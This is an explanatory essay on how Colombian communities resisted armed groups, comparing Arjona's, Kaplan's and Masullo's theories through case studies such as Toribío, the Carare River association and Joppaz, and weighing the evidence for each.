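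In 80% of the entries, civilians knew what rules they had to follow, which counts against the idea that war zones are lawless. In the analysis of resistance, Arjona found rebelocracy in almost half of the cases and aliocracy in about 30%. In the remaining 20%, armed groups were present but did not rule, often because they were fighting each other.

Under rebelocracy, the armed group ran its own justice system in 90% of cases, provided or regulated public goods, such as roads, in 60%, and interfered in elections in about half. In more than half, it imposed rules on domestic violence, personal appearance, sexual conduct and what people could say in public. The FARC and the paramilitaries were enemies with opposite ideologies, yet they governed in very similar ways, which suggests that ideology does little to explain why armed groups ruled some villages broadly and not others.

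Arjona measured the quality of institutions with short surveys built around vignettes, which described the same imagined situation to people in every community so that their answers could be compared. She also studied some of the communities in more depth, using interviews and secondary sources. By the survey measure, 29% of the 38 communities in the sample, or about eleven, had institutions that were both legitimate and effective before the armed group came. That is a small number on which to base a general claim.

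The 29% of communities with good institutions can't be matched to the 30% of cases under limited rule, because the first figure counts communities and the second counts years under a particular group. Even if both counted the same thing, similar totals would not show that they were the same places. The book tests the link directly, with a statistical analysis of more than 100 pairs of communities and armed groups. Shesterinina (2018), in *Book Review*, reports that Arjona finished the study confident that the theory holds across Colombia and fits many other wars. Shesterinina also notes that Arjona collected the detailed data on local order after working out her hypotheses, so she did not simply build the theory to fit the data.

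### Small victories under strong rulers

The researchers found partial resistance almost everywhere, even where people had very little to organize with. In one settlement in Caquetá, a FARC stronghold, most residents were migrants with no shared customs and no state to turn to. The FARC quickly became the government, and a leader who had arrived in 1980 described its control as total.

Even so, people there changed some of the FARC's decisions. The FARC had been killing young men who became addicted to drugs during the coca boom. A local leader told the guerrillas that addicts were ill and needed care, like people with malaria, and that nobody should be killed for being ill. After that, the FARC expelled addicts instead of killing them. The community won the same change for thieves who could not pay back what they had stolen. It also negotiated a beer tax to pay the schoolteachers.

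Reichhold (2025), in *Rebels do not take kindly to criticism*, also found through fieldwork in Caquetá that the FARC had accommodated civilian demands. He attributes rebels' responses to what civilians ask for and how powerful each side is. The leaders in Arjona's settlement asked the FARC to govern differently but never questioned its right to govern. Such requests evidently do not need strong institutions.

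Communities with good institutions instead used partial resistance to stop limited rule from growing. In Puerto Gaitán, in the department of Meta, a paramilitary commander promised to respect an Indigenous community's autonomy. He later offered to help its members set up a cooperative and to give them weapons for their defense. They turned down both offers because they believed they would lose their autonomy by accepting, and they kept the paramilitaries at a distance for more than 15 years.

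In Caño Mochuelo, in Arauca, the FARC left an Indigenous community to govern itself for about three years after arriving in 1987. Then a new commander began making threats and trying to interfere. Community leaders met with him and explained their institutions again, so the guerrillas tried to win over individual members. The community noticed and removed those members from its political organizations. The FARC went back to limited rule, which lasted for many more years. Removing the collaborators required an organization with clear membership and enough authority to expel people, which the settlers in Caquetá lacked.

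### Neighboring villages in Viotá

Communities with good institutions may differ from others in ways that also affect how armed groups treat them, such as being more remote, having less coca, or lying farther from an army base. To deal with this problem, *Institutions, Civilian Resistance, and Wartime Social Order* (Arjona, 2016) compares three villages in Viotá, a municipality in the mountains of central Colombia.

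Two of them, which she calls Librea and Zama to protect the people she interviewed, are less than two kilometers apart. The FARC controlled the area around them for about twelve years. In Librea it made the final decision in every dispute between residents, including divorces, inheritances and land borders. It also decided what the stores could sell, when people had to be home and who had to leave the village for good, and most people cooperated.

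In Zama, peasant leaders went on settling disputes, making rules and holding meetings where people decided important matters. The FARC tried to extend its power there too, but the community repeatedly held it back. One leader said people recognized him and his colleagues as the authority, and the guerrillas could not take this away.

The villages shared a history of peasant organizing, in which the Communist Party and the struggle for land were important. According to Arjona, this organization weakened in Librea but remained strong in Zama, and she links its decline in the area to growing prosperity. If she is right, a village can lose its capacity to resist during prosperous years, when people have little reason to maintain it.

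She calls the comparison a process-driven natural experiment. The same armed group held both villages in the same years, so differences between armed groups cannot explain why only one lived under broad rule. Differences in region or terrain are also unlikely to explain it. With so few villages, a researcher can also follow the process in detail and check whether each step in the theory happened. A statistical comparison could show that good institutions and limited rule go together, but not that guerrillas tried to take over village affairs and were pushed back.

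The design still has a weakness, because Zama's strong institutions were not assigned at random. Whatever preserved them might also have produced resistance independently, and the most obvious candidate is an unusually able group of leaders. Arjona examines leadership as a rival explanation in the book, but the effects of leadership and institutions are hard to separate in a single village, because good leaders tend to build good institutions, which tend to produce leaders in turn.

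### Toribío and the Indigenous Guard

The clearest example of full resistance is in Cauca, in southwestern Colombia, where about half of the country's Indigenous people live. In 1971 they founded the Regional Indigenous Council of Cauca (CRIC) to recover land and strengthen the *cabildos*, their autonomous village councils. By 2005 there were about 115 cabildos, and the movement had recovered some 60,000 hectares. It publicly rejects the presence of every armed actor on its territory, including the army.

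The FARC arrived in Toribío, one of the member communities, in the early 1980s and tried to regulate much of local life. A resident told Arjona that people did not really follow the guerrillas' rules, and that the rules disappeared over time. Most residents still regarded the cabildo as the authority.

In 2001, Indigenous communities in Cauca created the Indigenous Guard, an unarmed civil defense force under the cabildos' supervision. It had about 6,000 volunteers, including women, teenagers and elders. They warned communities when armed actors were near, recovered bodies and searched for kidnapped people.

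In 2004 a FARC commander stopped Toribío's mayor, Arquímedes Vitonás, on his way home from Caquetá and asked why he had not resigned, as the FARC had ordered all mayors to do. Vitonás replied that the community had elected him and that he obeyed the community. The commander took him captive. About 400 members of the Guard, carrying only the ceremonial canes that mark their authority, then searched the mountains until they found the guerrillas. They surrounded them and demanded the mayor's release, and the FARC let him go.

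Arjona argues that the guerrillas had no real choice, because killing 400 people would have done them too much political damage. But they could have shot a few and hoped that the others would run. The rescuers were protected by the likelihood that they would not run, which the guerrillas had reason to believe because the rescuers had worked together for years under councils they trusted.

The Guard also recovered other kidnapping victims, some from outside its communities. It applied the same principle to the state. In July 2013, after the army refused a public demand to leave, at least 1,000 residents gathered to physically remove the soldiers from their territory.

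Good institutions helped people in Toribío to go on governing themselves, but they did not keep the violence out. In the 2000s the surrounding mountains became more important to the war, and the FARC attacked the town more often. Some attacks were meant to keep the police away, but a leader of the Nasa, one of the region's main Indigenous peoples, also said that the FARC had always seen the community's autonomy as a threat. Arjona allows for this by saying that where territory is valuable enough, an armed group may try to impose broad rule even though it expects resistance.

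The community that Arjona studied in Nudo de Paramillo, a mountainous natural park in the north, had neither the ethnic identity nor the support from a large regional movement that might explain Toribío's resistance. Migrants had founded it in the 1970s, at least a day's journey from the municipal capital, where there was no state presence. They built a large cooperative that had clear rules for solving problems and at one point owned more than 1,000 cows.

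When the FARC came, it attended the cooperative's meetings and told the members what they could do and where they could go. Many of these poor farmers found its ideology appealing, but they had governed themselves for years and did not want to stop. They told the commander that they needed neither his militiamen nor his guidance. After a long argument with threats and insults on both sides, he agreed to leave the cooperative alone. So institutions can support this kind of resistance without being ancient, and a couple of decades of running a cattle business together may be enough.

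### What the evidence leaves open

The greatest weakness in the data is that people described their old institutions after they knew how the war had turned out. Residents of a village that held off the FARC may remember their council as wiser and more respected than it was, while those in a village that gave in may remember only the quarrels. Such memories would make institutional quality appear to predict autonomy even if it had no effect.

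Arjona acknowledges the problem, but says researchers have to rely on testimony because no archives record such changes for even a few communities. She combined group discussions, individual interviews and secondary sources so that each might reveal errors in the others. This should catch an individual's mistakes, but it is less likely to expose a flattering story that the whole village believes. The evidence from Cauca is stronger in this respect, because the CRIC was publicly recovering land and building up its councils about a decade before the FARC reached Toribío.

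Successful deterrence is also hard to detect. If a commander backs off because he expects trouble, researchers have no resistance to observe, and the village looks much like one he does not care about. In about 35% of the cases involving guerrillas and 20% of those involving paramilitaries, fighters showed up no more than once a month. Some villages may have lived under limited rule because armed groups came too rarely to impose anything more.

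The theory is still testable. Evidence would count against it if armed groups regularly imposed broad rule on communities with good institutions and met no organized resistance, or if limited rule were just as common where institutions were poor. Arjona can also cite cases like Zama and Caño Mochuelo, where the armed group tried to expand its rule and people visibly stopped it.

It is less clear how a commander knows what a village is capable of. Shesterinina observes that the book assumes rebels have some information, and asks how much resistance it takes to change a group's behavior. In an earlier paper, Arjona extended the theory to cover what armed groups know about local institutions. In the book, she suggests that they sometimes find out through violence, including attacks on local leaders. If she is right, a village may have to lose people before its strong institutions begin to protect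 it.

The theory also explains autonomy better than it explains noncooperation. Armed groups collected contributions in about 90% of the aliocracy cases, so most villages that kept their own councils were still feeding or paying an armed group. Zama's leaders said they had to obey the FARC in certain ways because it had the weapons, and it asked them, among other things, not to talk to the army. The farmers of Nudo de Paramillo offered the commander information if he needed it and kept making contributions. Their deal would have ended if the FARC had caught them cooperating with the army. Any of this cooperation with the FARC would break the rules of San José.

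Arjona includes these concessions in her definition of aliocracy. She set out to explain who governs a village, and the farmers of Nudo de Paramillo did keep their cooperative. But a community that pays one side and informs for it is cooperating with that side, and the other side may treat it as an enemy. Good institutions probably help a community refuse completely, but her evidence does not show that they are enough.

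People may not always be better off when an armed group leaves them alone. Ibáñez, Arjona and colleagues (2023) followed Colombian households after the war to see how they coped with bad weather. Those in areas where armed groups had been present but had intervened little or not at all coped worse than those who had lived under rebel rule. The researchers link the difference to the armed groups' improvements to roads and other infrastructure, their role in settling disputes and their close ties with residents. The finding covers only resilience to weather shocks, not how many people died or how free they felt. But it suggests that a village without a working government of its own can be worse off in some ways when nobody else governs it either.

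San José does not fit the theory neatly, because Arjona limits her argument to places where one armed group is in control, while San José's farmers refused when several groups were fighting over their land. She notes that most organized resistance in Colombia has followed long and intense violence, not an armed group's attempt to impose broad rule. But in her own fieldwork she found several communities that openly resisted such attempts before any violence broke out, and all of them had a history of good institutions.

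The farmers of San José, by contrast, created their Internal Council and its rules only when they decided to refuse, with outside help and while under attack. Those institutions have proved strong, though they did not exist when the first armed group arrived. If a community can build strong institutions this late, people can change the quality of institutions during a war. Researchers have begun to try, and *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* describes one such attempt, a field experiment on security and justice in rural Colombia.

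## The view that everyday organization protects civilians

Arjona's theory is mainly about who governs a village during a war, while Oliver Kaplan, a political scientist at the University of Denver, focuses more on who gets killed there. He thinks a village with a working council and neighbors who trust one another can reduce the killing by managing the armed groups around it, often without declaring neutrality. *Resisting War* (Kaplan 2017) bases this argument on fieldwork and statistics from Colombia and extends it to Afghanistan, Pakistan, Syria and the Philippines.

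He starts from the premise that armed groups exploit divisions among civilians. In a 2013 lecture for ICNC, an organization that studies nonviolent movements, he argued that social cohesion gives communities a better chance of acting together to deceive or influence armed groups. Keeping quiet and hoping to be left alone offers only limited protection. In *Follow up questions for Dr. Oliver Kaplan from his webinar presentation*, Kaplan (2016) explains that apathy does not stop a commander from dividing a village and winning over part of it, which is dangerous if a rival group later comes to retaliate.

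Kaplan studies both formal and informal peace communities, according to The Stanford Daily's *Alumnus explores how communities restructure in the face of violence* (2022). The formal ones are settlements like San José that announce their position to everyone. The informal ones include religious and Indigenous groups that became centers of collective action during the war.

Kaplan gives particular weight to junta councils. A junta generally has one representative from each household and is independent of the state, according to EGAP's *How Can States Consolidate Peace after Civil War*. In *How Civilian Organizations Affect Civil War Violence*, Kaplan (2017) describes how a few sociologists went to the village of Saucío, north of Bogotá, in 1959 to study a new community development program. Such programs had nothing to do with protecting people from guerrillas. But juntas taught rural people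 to coordinate where the state was absent, and they could use the same skills when armed groups arrived, as Ponce de León notes in a review of the book's Spanish edition, *Resistir la guerra. O cómo se protegen a sí mismas las comunidades*.

### Quiet strategies

The least confrontational strategy is avoidance. Peace Science Digest's *Colombia in Focus* summarizes what Kaplan found when he visited El Bagre in March 2017. Several armed groups were competing for territory the FARC had left in this municipality in northwestern Colombia. Villages warned each other about danger so that people could keep away from the fighting. Residents also avoided contact with armed men so that nobody would take them for supporters of the other side. The juntas in El Bagre were weaker than in much of the country, which suggests that a community does not need an exceptional organization to practice avoidance.

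Communities also develop norms against joining or helping armed groups. If one family's son becomes a guerrilla, he can endanger his relatives and neighbors, because paramilitaries may come to suspect them too. Kaplan (2017), in *Conclusions and Policy Implications*, describes the community's collective action problem as the opposite of recruitment, in which a commander has to persuade people to take risks for his cause. The village has to persuade them to turn down his offers, even when the pay or protection would make an individual better off.

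Settling disputes works in a similar way. A farmer in a dispute with his neighbor over a fence can get even by telling a commander that the neighbor is an informer. He has less reason to do so if the junta settles the dispute first. Arjona studied disputes as a source of authority for armed groups, while Kaplan focuses on the killings that private quarrels can lead to.

Deception depends even more on cohesion. If soldiers ask ten households which way the guerrillas went and nine claim to have seen nothing, a truthful answer from the tenth exposes the others. Villagers need to know in advance that their neighbors will keep to the same story. A failed lie may also leave them worse off than an open refusal, because the soldiers then have evidence that the village was hiding something.

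### Protest and negotiation

Open protest seems much more dangerous, but it sometimes works. In *Nudging Armed Groups*, Kaplan (2013) tries to explain why, using interviews with 28 former fighters, about three-quarters of them guerrillas and the rest paramilitaries. He focuses on two FARC units, the 22nd and 42nd fronts, in western Cundinamarca, the department around Bogotá, from the late 1990s to 2003.

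The 42nd Front had rules about how to treat civilians, and one of its early commanders, known as Paulo, investigated people suspected of helping the enemy. Around 2000, harsher commanders took over. Former members said the front stopped investigating properly and killed civilians by mistake. Some lower-ranking members disliked this but were afraid to speak up.

The guerrillas liked to call whole villages to meetings because it was the quickest way to make demands of everyone. When villagers objected together at these meetings, the commander's bodyguards, foot soldiers and militiamen heard them as well as the commander, and each fighter knew that the others had heard. Back at camp, fighters who already had doubts could bring up the villagers' complaint instead of presenting the criticism as their own. Kaplan calls this "normative cover" for reformers. A farmer who complains alone to three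 men collecting a tax does not give reformers the same cover.

In some villages people told the guerrillas that they did not want them there. In others they negotiated, pointing out that the fighters might leave tomorrow and the peasants would then suffer for the fighters' mistakes. The fronts debated these complaints in their internal assemblies and eventually punished some commanders. Former members reported fewer killings. They also said that fighters stayed less often in civilians' houses, a practice that had put the owners at risk from the army and paramilitaries.

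One former mid-level commander said that killing one or two people who resisted was one thing, but killing a whole community was going too far. According to USIP's *Resisting War*, other former fighters told Kaplan that they had weighed a community's solidarity and the moral and reputational risks of a massacre when deciding whether to use force. These accounts support Arjona's argument about safety in numbers, which depends on commanders thinking this way.

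Still, former fighters have an obvious reason to remember themselves as reluctant. Kaplan presents the influence of protest as a plausible interpretation, and his evidence for the decline in killings is what his interviewees reported. It is also hard to tell how much morality mattered, because the interviewees mixed moral reasons with practical ones, such as the fear of losing public support.

### Rhetorical traps

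Civilians use a *rhetorical trap* when they confront an armed group with the difference between what it claims to stand for and what it does. In Cundinamarca, for example, villagers reminded the FARC that it was supposed to be on the peasants' side. Civilians who do this try to embarrass the group rather than reward or threaten it, and they leave it a way to correct its behavior without losing face.

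Kaplan (2018), in *How Civilians Talk Their Way out of Violence*, retells a case from 1998 recorded by the Colombian anthropologist Weildler Guerra Curvelo. Guerrillas of the Popular Liberation Army, a smaller Marxist group, had kidnapped a young woman of the Wayuu, an Indigenous people of northern Colombia, to extort money. A Wayuu delegation visited one of the group's commanders in prison. An elder told him that his men were surely no fools and that he could not believe they would abduct a helpless woman for no reason, so she must have wronged them. He asked whether she had stolen goats or hurt a relative of the commander's, and said that if she had, her people would pay compensation, as was their custom. He added that he would gladly have had the commander as a guest and sacrificed his best goat for him.

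The elder's politeness left the commander with poor options. He could invent an offense, or admit that revolutionaries had seized a defenseless woman for money. It was easiest to treat the kidnapping as an error and let her go. Kaplan does not report whether the guerrillas released her, so the story illustrates the technique but is weak evidence that it works.

Some traps are meant for a wider audience. After the Taliban shot the schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai in Pakistan in 2012, Muslim clerics publicly accused the group of violating Islamic precepts. Kaplan expects traps to be more practical when an armed group is willing to talk and has already made commitments, for example in a code of conduct. But fighters who feel insulted may retaliate. He says researchers still need to study how well the technique works.

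### The association on the Carare River

The Peasant Workers Association of the Carare River (ATCC), based around the village of La India in central Colombia, is Kaplan's most detailed case. Armed groups had been passing through the area for years. *Civilian Autonomy in Civil War* (Kaplan 2017) describes a soccer match there in the early 1970s. Guerrillas in peasant clothes came out of the forest and asked to play, and the villagers, who were short of players, let them. An army patrol arrived soon afterward. The villagers' friendly gesture could easily have looked like collaboration.

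By 1987, the community had lived through years of atrocities, and several armed groups had given residents an ultimatum to leave, join one of them or be killed. One night in February, a few leaders of village councils along the river met secretly. Kaplan (2017), in *The Institution of the ATCC*, reconstructs what they discussed. If they joined the army or the paramilitaries, the guerrillas would kill them, and if they joined the guerrillas, the paramilitaries would. One man suggested that they find weapons and defend themselves. Others replied that they were not soldiers and would easily be crushed, and that armed groups would then have every right to attack them.

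They decided to stay, run their own affairs and take no part in the war. They then traveled in motorized canoes to find the armed groups and tell them so. After many months of talks, the groups accepted. Masullo classifies this as pacted noncooperation, because the refusal rested on agreements with the armed groups. These men were respected family men who had known each other for a long time and already led their villages' councils, so they did not have to build an organization from very little, as the founders of San José did.

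An armed group that accepted the community's neutrality in principle might still hear that a certain farmer was working for its enemies. The ATCC therefore developed a procedure to investigate threats against people accused of collaboration. Members known as conciliators looked into the accusation and talked with the group that had made the threat. If the accused person was innocent, the association could vouch for him. If he had helped the group's enemies, it tried to get him a second chance, on the understanding that he would stop.

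Kaplan says organizations of this kind often stop taking responsibility for people who ignore warnings and keep helping an armed group. When someone at his 2013 lecture asked whether such investigations amounted to giving armed groups people to kill, he replied that they mainly gave people a second chance and discouraged others from getting involved. The question is still fair, because the armed group could easily guess why the association had stopped defending someone.

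The ATCC's procedure was also far from San José's kind of refusal, because either vouching for an accused man or declining to do so gives a commander information he can use. People on the Carare accepted some regular dealings with commanders because otherwise the commanders would act on rumors.

### Why checking an accusation can save a life

Commanders often cannot tell a true accusation from a false one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a commander hears 100 accusations of informing, 30 of them true. He would rather not kill innocent people, since it turns others against him, but he thinks leaving an informer alone would harm him three times as much as killing an innocent person. He will therefore kill anyone he thinks has more than a 25 percent chance of being guilty. If he has only the accusations to go on, each accused person has a 30 percent chance of being guilty, so he kills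 all 100, including 70 who are innocent.

Now suppose a village organization investigates and clears 63 of the 70 innocent people, but also clears three of the 30 informers by mistake. A cleared person now has a 3 in 66 chance of being an informer, or less than 5 percent. The commander does better by leaving all 66 alone, even though he knows the organization makes mistakes.

But if the organization cleared everyone, its decisions would give him no information. The chance of guilt would go back to 30 percent, and he would kill all 100 again. So although the ATCC's willingness to stop defending people who kept breaking the rules was harsh, it probably helped the association protect the innocent. The commander also has to believe that the investigators are honest and know their neighbors well, which gives an association of long-standing residents an advantage over an outside agency.

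Second chances can save some of the guilty too. An armed group mostly wants a villager to stop helping its enemy, so it gains little by killing him if a warning from his neighbors makes him stop. People may also make fewer false accusations once they know someone will check them.

### Threats and deaths on the Carare

Lists of killings leave out the people an organization saved. For *Protecting civilians in civil war* (2013), Kaplan therefore held focus groups with the ATCC's conciliators and built a database of acts of violence and threats, including threats that the association defused. He concluded that the association was a critical factor in limiting violence in a region where other theories would have predicted continued killing.

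Kaplan (2017), in *Supplementary Documentation on the ATCC*, divides the region's history into three periods and concentrates on the 1990s, when violence there was surprisingly absent. Paramilitaries did murder three of the association's leaders and a journalist, Silvia Duzán, in the nearby town of Cimitarra in February 1990, but the region then had years of relative calm while the war worsened in much of the country.

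Kaplan considers several other explanations for the calm, including national trends in violence, peace overtures, changes in rebel discipline, international support and shifts in territorial control. He compares the ATCC's area with neighboring regions where the same armed groups probably operated, and asks what would have happened if certain conditions had been different. This gives him eleven cases for testing seven possible explanations. Some of these cases are hypothetical, so they test his reasoning more than they add evidence.

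The conciliators are also the people most likely to remember the association's successes. Some of the threats they got withdrawn may have been bluffs, in which case the withdrawal saved nobody's life. Kaplan had some protection against this problem because he could also use the association's records. According to Ponce de León, Kaplan studied the minutes of meetings and the notes in their margins, where members recorded their decisions, hopes and doubts. One resident Kaplan interviewed in La India in 2007 said he would be dead without the association's mediation.

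A comparison of two villages supports the argument. In 1998, paramilitaries killed 12 woodcutters in San Tropel and threw their bodies into the Carare. In 2001, the same paramilitary group prepared to kill 11 residents of La India, but the ATCC intervened and all 11 survived. The association was 14 years old by then, not "newly formed" as The Stanford Daily calls it, so it had a long record of dealing with armed groups. Kaplan attributes the difference to civilian organization, which is reasonable, though the paramilitaries' aims may have changed in the three years between the events.

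### Junta councils and homicide

Kaplan also tested whether ordinary organization was associated with less violence across Colombia. His statistical study covered all of the country's municipalities, and those with many juntas tended to have lower homicide rates, according to a review by Helga Malmin Binningsbø of the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

The best-known number from this research is a reduction of about 25 percent, but people have repeated it loosely. InterAction's *Resisting War*, a notice for a panel discussion, describes it as a drop in violence "in some cases" where communities are more organized. Kaplan's own figure is narrower. According to The Stanford Daily, a slide he showed at Stanford in October 2022 listed homicide rates as 25 percent lower where there was a high presence of juntas. The homicide data came from CINEP, which also counted the dead in San José.

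The figure therefore describes homicide rates, not violence in general. A 25 percent reduction would mean, for example, 60 homicides per 100,000 people instead of 80. The figure also seems to compare municipalities with different numbers of juntas, so it does not show that homicides fell by a quarter after villagers organized, or that joining a junta makes a person 25 percent safer. The estimate is hard to judge because the newspaper did not report the years, the control variables or what counted as a high presence. Places with many juntas may also have had less coca or less valuable land, which could explain some of the difference.

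A municipality is also a large unit for testing a theory about villages, since it can contain dozens of settlements and the killings may have happened in those without a working council (junta). The number of juntas doesn't show much about whether people trusted them. Ponce de León adds that the available data on juntas are scarce and poor. Causation can also run in both directions, since violence can reduce the number of juntas when armed men kill their leaders and people stop attending meetings.

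Who controlled the juntas also matters. The FARC and other armed groups tried to take them over and in many cases succeeded, according to *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War*. The FARC used juntas to settle disputes, control the movement of goods and people, and gather intelligence, according to a presentation of the same research. A municipality full of juntas under FARC control might have few homicides because the guerrillas were firmly in charge. In the statistics, this would look like evidence that civilian organization protects people, although Arjona would call it rebelocracy.

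Besides analyzing statistics, Kaplan studied individual towns closely. He chose them by matching, a method of finding places that are similar on measured characteristics. His research included eleven months of fieldwork and hundreds of interviews, and Binningsbø thinks the case studies are the best part of the book. They cover only a few places, but they provide better evidence that people used their organizations to influence armed groups than the 25 percent figure does.

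### Cooperatives after the peace agreement

Dávila Saad (2025), in *Collective Action and Civilian Agency in Conflict*, studies two other kinds of everyday organization, agricultural cooperatives and peasant associations. She compares their presence with rates of victimization across Colombian municipalities from 2016 to 2022, after the government's agreement with the FARC. In the areas hit hardest by the war, stronger local organizing was associated with less violence, especially where people belonged to cooperatives.

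The relationship varied from place to place, and she does not claim that cooperatives caused the difference. Part of her analysis compares municipalities' averages over the whole period. This can show that places with more cooperative members were safer, but not that a place became safer as its cooperative grew. Farmers may also find it easier to run a cooperative where fewer people threaten them.

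Her study is still useful because it covers a different period and different organizations from Kaplan's. She also examines Sur del Tolima, the region where the FARC began, using testimonies collected by Colombia's Truth Commission. People there resisted armed groups through quiet refusal and protected one another through informal networks. The FARC dominated much of this region, which allowed local arrangements to last, so the cooperatives may owe some of their survival to stable guerrilla control. Dávila Saad warns that armed groups can co-opt cooperatives and that some collapse. Cooperatives also need political support and a stable economy to survive.

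### When the strategies fail

Kaplan accepts that armed groups' interests strongly affect how much violence they use and whether they tolerate civilian demands. But he finds that communities under similar kinds of control suffer different amounts of violence, and he attributes part of the difference to how well they are organized. He names three conditions that worked together for the ATCC: the investigations, norms against violence among residents, and armed groups that were not too hostile to the arrangement.

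Villagers have the least control over the last condition. The commander in the invented example spared the 66 people because he saw some disadvantage in killing innocent people. If he saw none, he would kill them even on a 5 percent suspicion. Kaplan expects protest and persuasion to work best on armed groups that have moderate discipline and whose members disagree about violence. A group committed to extermination has few doubters for villagers to encourage. He thinks civilians generally have poor prospects against genocide, though he says Muslims in Rwanda sometimes stayed out of the killing through cohesion and neutrality.

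Civilians can also lose influence over armed groups as a war goes on. By late 2012, Syrian activists in the Local Coordination Committees had persuaded at least 25 rebel units to sign codes of conduct. As the fighting intensified, rebels became more abusive and more communities fled. Kaplan thinks this made the rebels harder to influence, and a community cannot use its council to pressure a commander once most of its residents have left.

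Kaplan's *Resisting War* records that the ATCC also weakened after the calm years, and that violence resurged in its area. Part of the problem may have been internal. Kaplan's (2017) *A Theory of Civilian Decision-Making in Civil War* quotes a resident who complained in 1995 that many people wrongly expected the association to defend each of them, when they should have been defending the association. This is a familiar danger for a successful organization, because members who feel safe have less reason to work for it.

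The armed groups changed too. The United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), a national federation of paramilitaries, was present in the area and had not taken part in the 1987 talks. In 2001 a FARC commander told people near La India that the guerrillas respected the association and that it should become stronger. His support could not protect anyone from the paramilitaries, and it may even have made them more suspicious of the association.

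San José poses a different problem for Kaplan, because its members stayed organized while armed groups kept killing them. When someone raised this case after his 2013 lecture, he asked whether collective action is successful if it lasts but does not reduce violence. He said that people under such pressure face a tough choice between leaving and suffering violence.

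## The view that beliefs and leaders decide how a community refuses

San José and the association on the Carare River (ATCC) were both well organized, but they refused in different ways. The Carare villagers negotiated their neutrality with the commanders, while the farmers of San José announced theirs without asking anyone. Juan Masullo thinks the difference comes from what people in each place believed about violence and politics, and from the leaders and allies who put those beliefs to use.

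*A theory of civilian noncooperation with armed groups* treats the decision to refuse and the way people refuse as separate problems. In this account, a sudden rise in violence makes people want to refuse, and they can act on this wish if they have organized together before, have outside support, or both. Ideas then shape how they refuse. Strong norms against violence make an unarmed campaign more likely. Exposure to oppositional ideologies, meaning political ideas that call for open struggle against the powerful, makes a confrontational campaign more likely.

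Beliefs have this effect only if someone turns them into a plan. Masullo calls people who do this political entrepreneurs, and they can be local leaders or outsiders such as priests. Their ideas have to make sense to the community. In Vietnam, the first Communist organizers had studied in Europe or in French schools, and they failed to mobilize peasants who could not relate to their concepts.

### Three forms of refusal

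In *oblique* noncooperation, people refuse through activities that seem unrelated to the war. In *pacted* noncooperation, they discuss the terms with armed groups before declaring their position, though they will not negotiate the refusal itself. In *unilateral* noncooperation, they set the terms alone and announce them publicly.

Joppaz, the Youth's Project of Peace, is the oblique case. It began in 2000 in the Colombian municipality of San Carlos, where a paramilitary unit, the Bloque Metro, was challenging the FARC's control and violence against residents had risen sharply. Armed men, mostly paramilitaries, kept trying to recruit high school students. Six students asked the Catholic Church's social ministry for help. With support from the ministry and volunteer firefighters, they began holding evenings in the street where people played board games and drank hot chocolate from communal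 pots. Eight to ten people came at first, and later about 50.

The armed groups had imposed a curfew from dusk to dawn, so anyone who came to the evening gatherings was disobeying them. The gatherings also kept teenagers away from recruiters and brought together neighbors who had grown afraid of one another, at a time when distrust was leading people to denounce each other. One participant called the campaign "visible and invisible," because people gathered in the streets but stayed out of the central square.

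Hallward, Masullo and Mouly (2017) note that wartime campaigns commonly take subtle forms like this, while scholars of civil resistance often study marches and demonstrations. But Joppaz built no institutions like San José's, so it is harder to tell how much help its participants denied the armed groups during the rest of the day.

The ATCC's pacted refusal was less strict toward fighters than San José's unilateral refusal. Fighters could cross the association's area and even stay overnight, as long as they kept out of members' houses and did not use its shop or boats. The association also agreed to ask commanders for an explanation before publicly denouncing any violence. It kept this promise even after three of its leaders were murdered in 1990. San José bans fighters from its land and has publicly accused armed groups of crimes since it was founded.

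| | Joppaz | ATCC | San José |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2000 | 1987 | 1997 |
| Form of refusal | Oblique | Pacted | Unilateral |
| Main source of nonviolent norms | Catholic Church | Adventist Church | Catholic Church and its allies |
| Influence of oppositional ideologies | None | Weak | Strong |
| Capacity to organize | Lower | High | High |
| Level of confrontation | Low | Moderate | High |

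### Why these communities stayed unarmed

The founders of Joppaz originally planned something more like a protest to resist recruitment, and some of them said they had not thought about "peace" at all until they went to the Church. Its staff encouraged them to talk about peace and reconciliation, and participants later began wearing white T-shirts and lighting candles, as people did at Church events. This change is good evidence that the Church influenced the campaign, though the students might well have stayed unarmed without it.

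In San José, a few villagers told Masullo that they had privately considered taking up arms. They never proposed it because they feared their neighbors would shun them and important allies would leave. Masullo takes this as evidence that norms of nonviolence had made armed resistance almost taboo. But the outside allies made nonviolence a condition of their support, so it is hard to tell whether villagers went along out of moral belief or for practical reasons.

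La India, the ATCC's home village, is a better test, because influential people there did want to fight. Josué Vargas, who became the association's first president, had been close to the Liberal guerrillas during La Violencia. After the 1987 ultimatum, he proposed that the villagers arm themselves. Julio, the leader of the village's Adventist Church, answered, "The Adventists don't kill." About 35 percent of the villagers were Adventists, and Vargas knew that refusal would need almost everyone to take part, so he dropped his proposal.

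Nearly all the ordinary villagers Masullo interviewed said they would have rejected armed resistance. He acknowledges that almost 30 years of nonviolence had probably influenced their answers.

In the doctoral dissertation *A Theory on the Rise and Fall of Resistance in Civil Wars*, Ortega Poveda (2022) argues that practical reasons mattered too. The founders recalled thinking that if they armed themselves against one group, they would still face the others. Nearby examples were also discouraging. In 1982 and 1983, the paramilitaries of Puerto Boyacá, whom Vargas wanted to imitate, had killed around 70 people in 12 massacres in the surrounding municipality. In 1983, the FARC refused to give weapons to a nearby village that was expecting a paramilitary attack, and then failed to protect it.

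Vargas knew about these dangers and still proposed arming. This suggests that the Adventists' refusal made a difference, even if fear would have led many villagers to refuse as well.

### Why some communities refuse more openly

San José's farmers had decades of experience with left-wing politics. Early settlers had worked with the Communist Party and a national peasant association, and many villagers later joined the banana workers' marches and strikes. In 1991, more than 90 percent of the village's voters supported the Patriotic Union, a left-wing party that the FARC had helped to create. One community leader told Masullo that she had learned in the Communist Party how to organize people. The peace community's weekly day of shared work resembles a custom of the older peasant associations.

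San Carlos also had a radical past. In the 1970s and 1980s, a civic movement there fought large infrastructure projects, and in 1984 the town stayed on strike for days after others in the region had stopped. The state repressed the movement, and paramilitaries threatened and killed its leaders. Between January 1988 and October 1991, 66 social and political activists were killed in the region. The students who founded Joppaz had no connection to this movement and avoided any reminder of it.

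La India's residents had seen something similar, which they still call the "extermination of the left." Many of the survivors had kept out of politics. One of the ATCC's founders still considered himself a Marxist-Leninist but never brought it up in the association's meetings.

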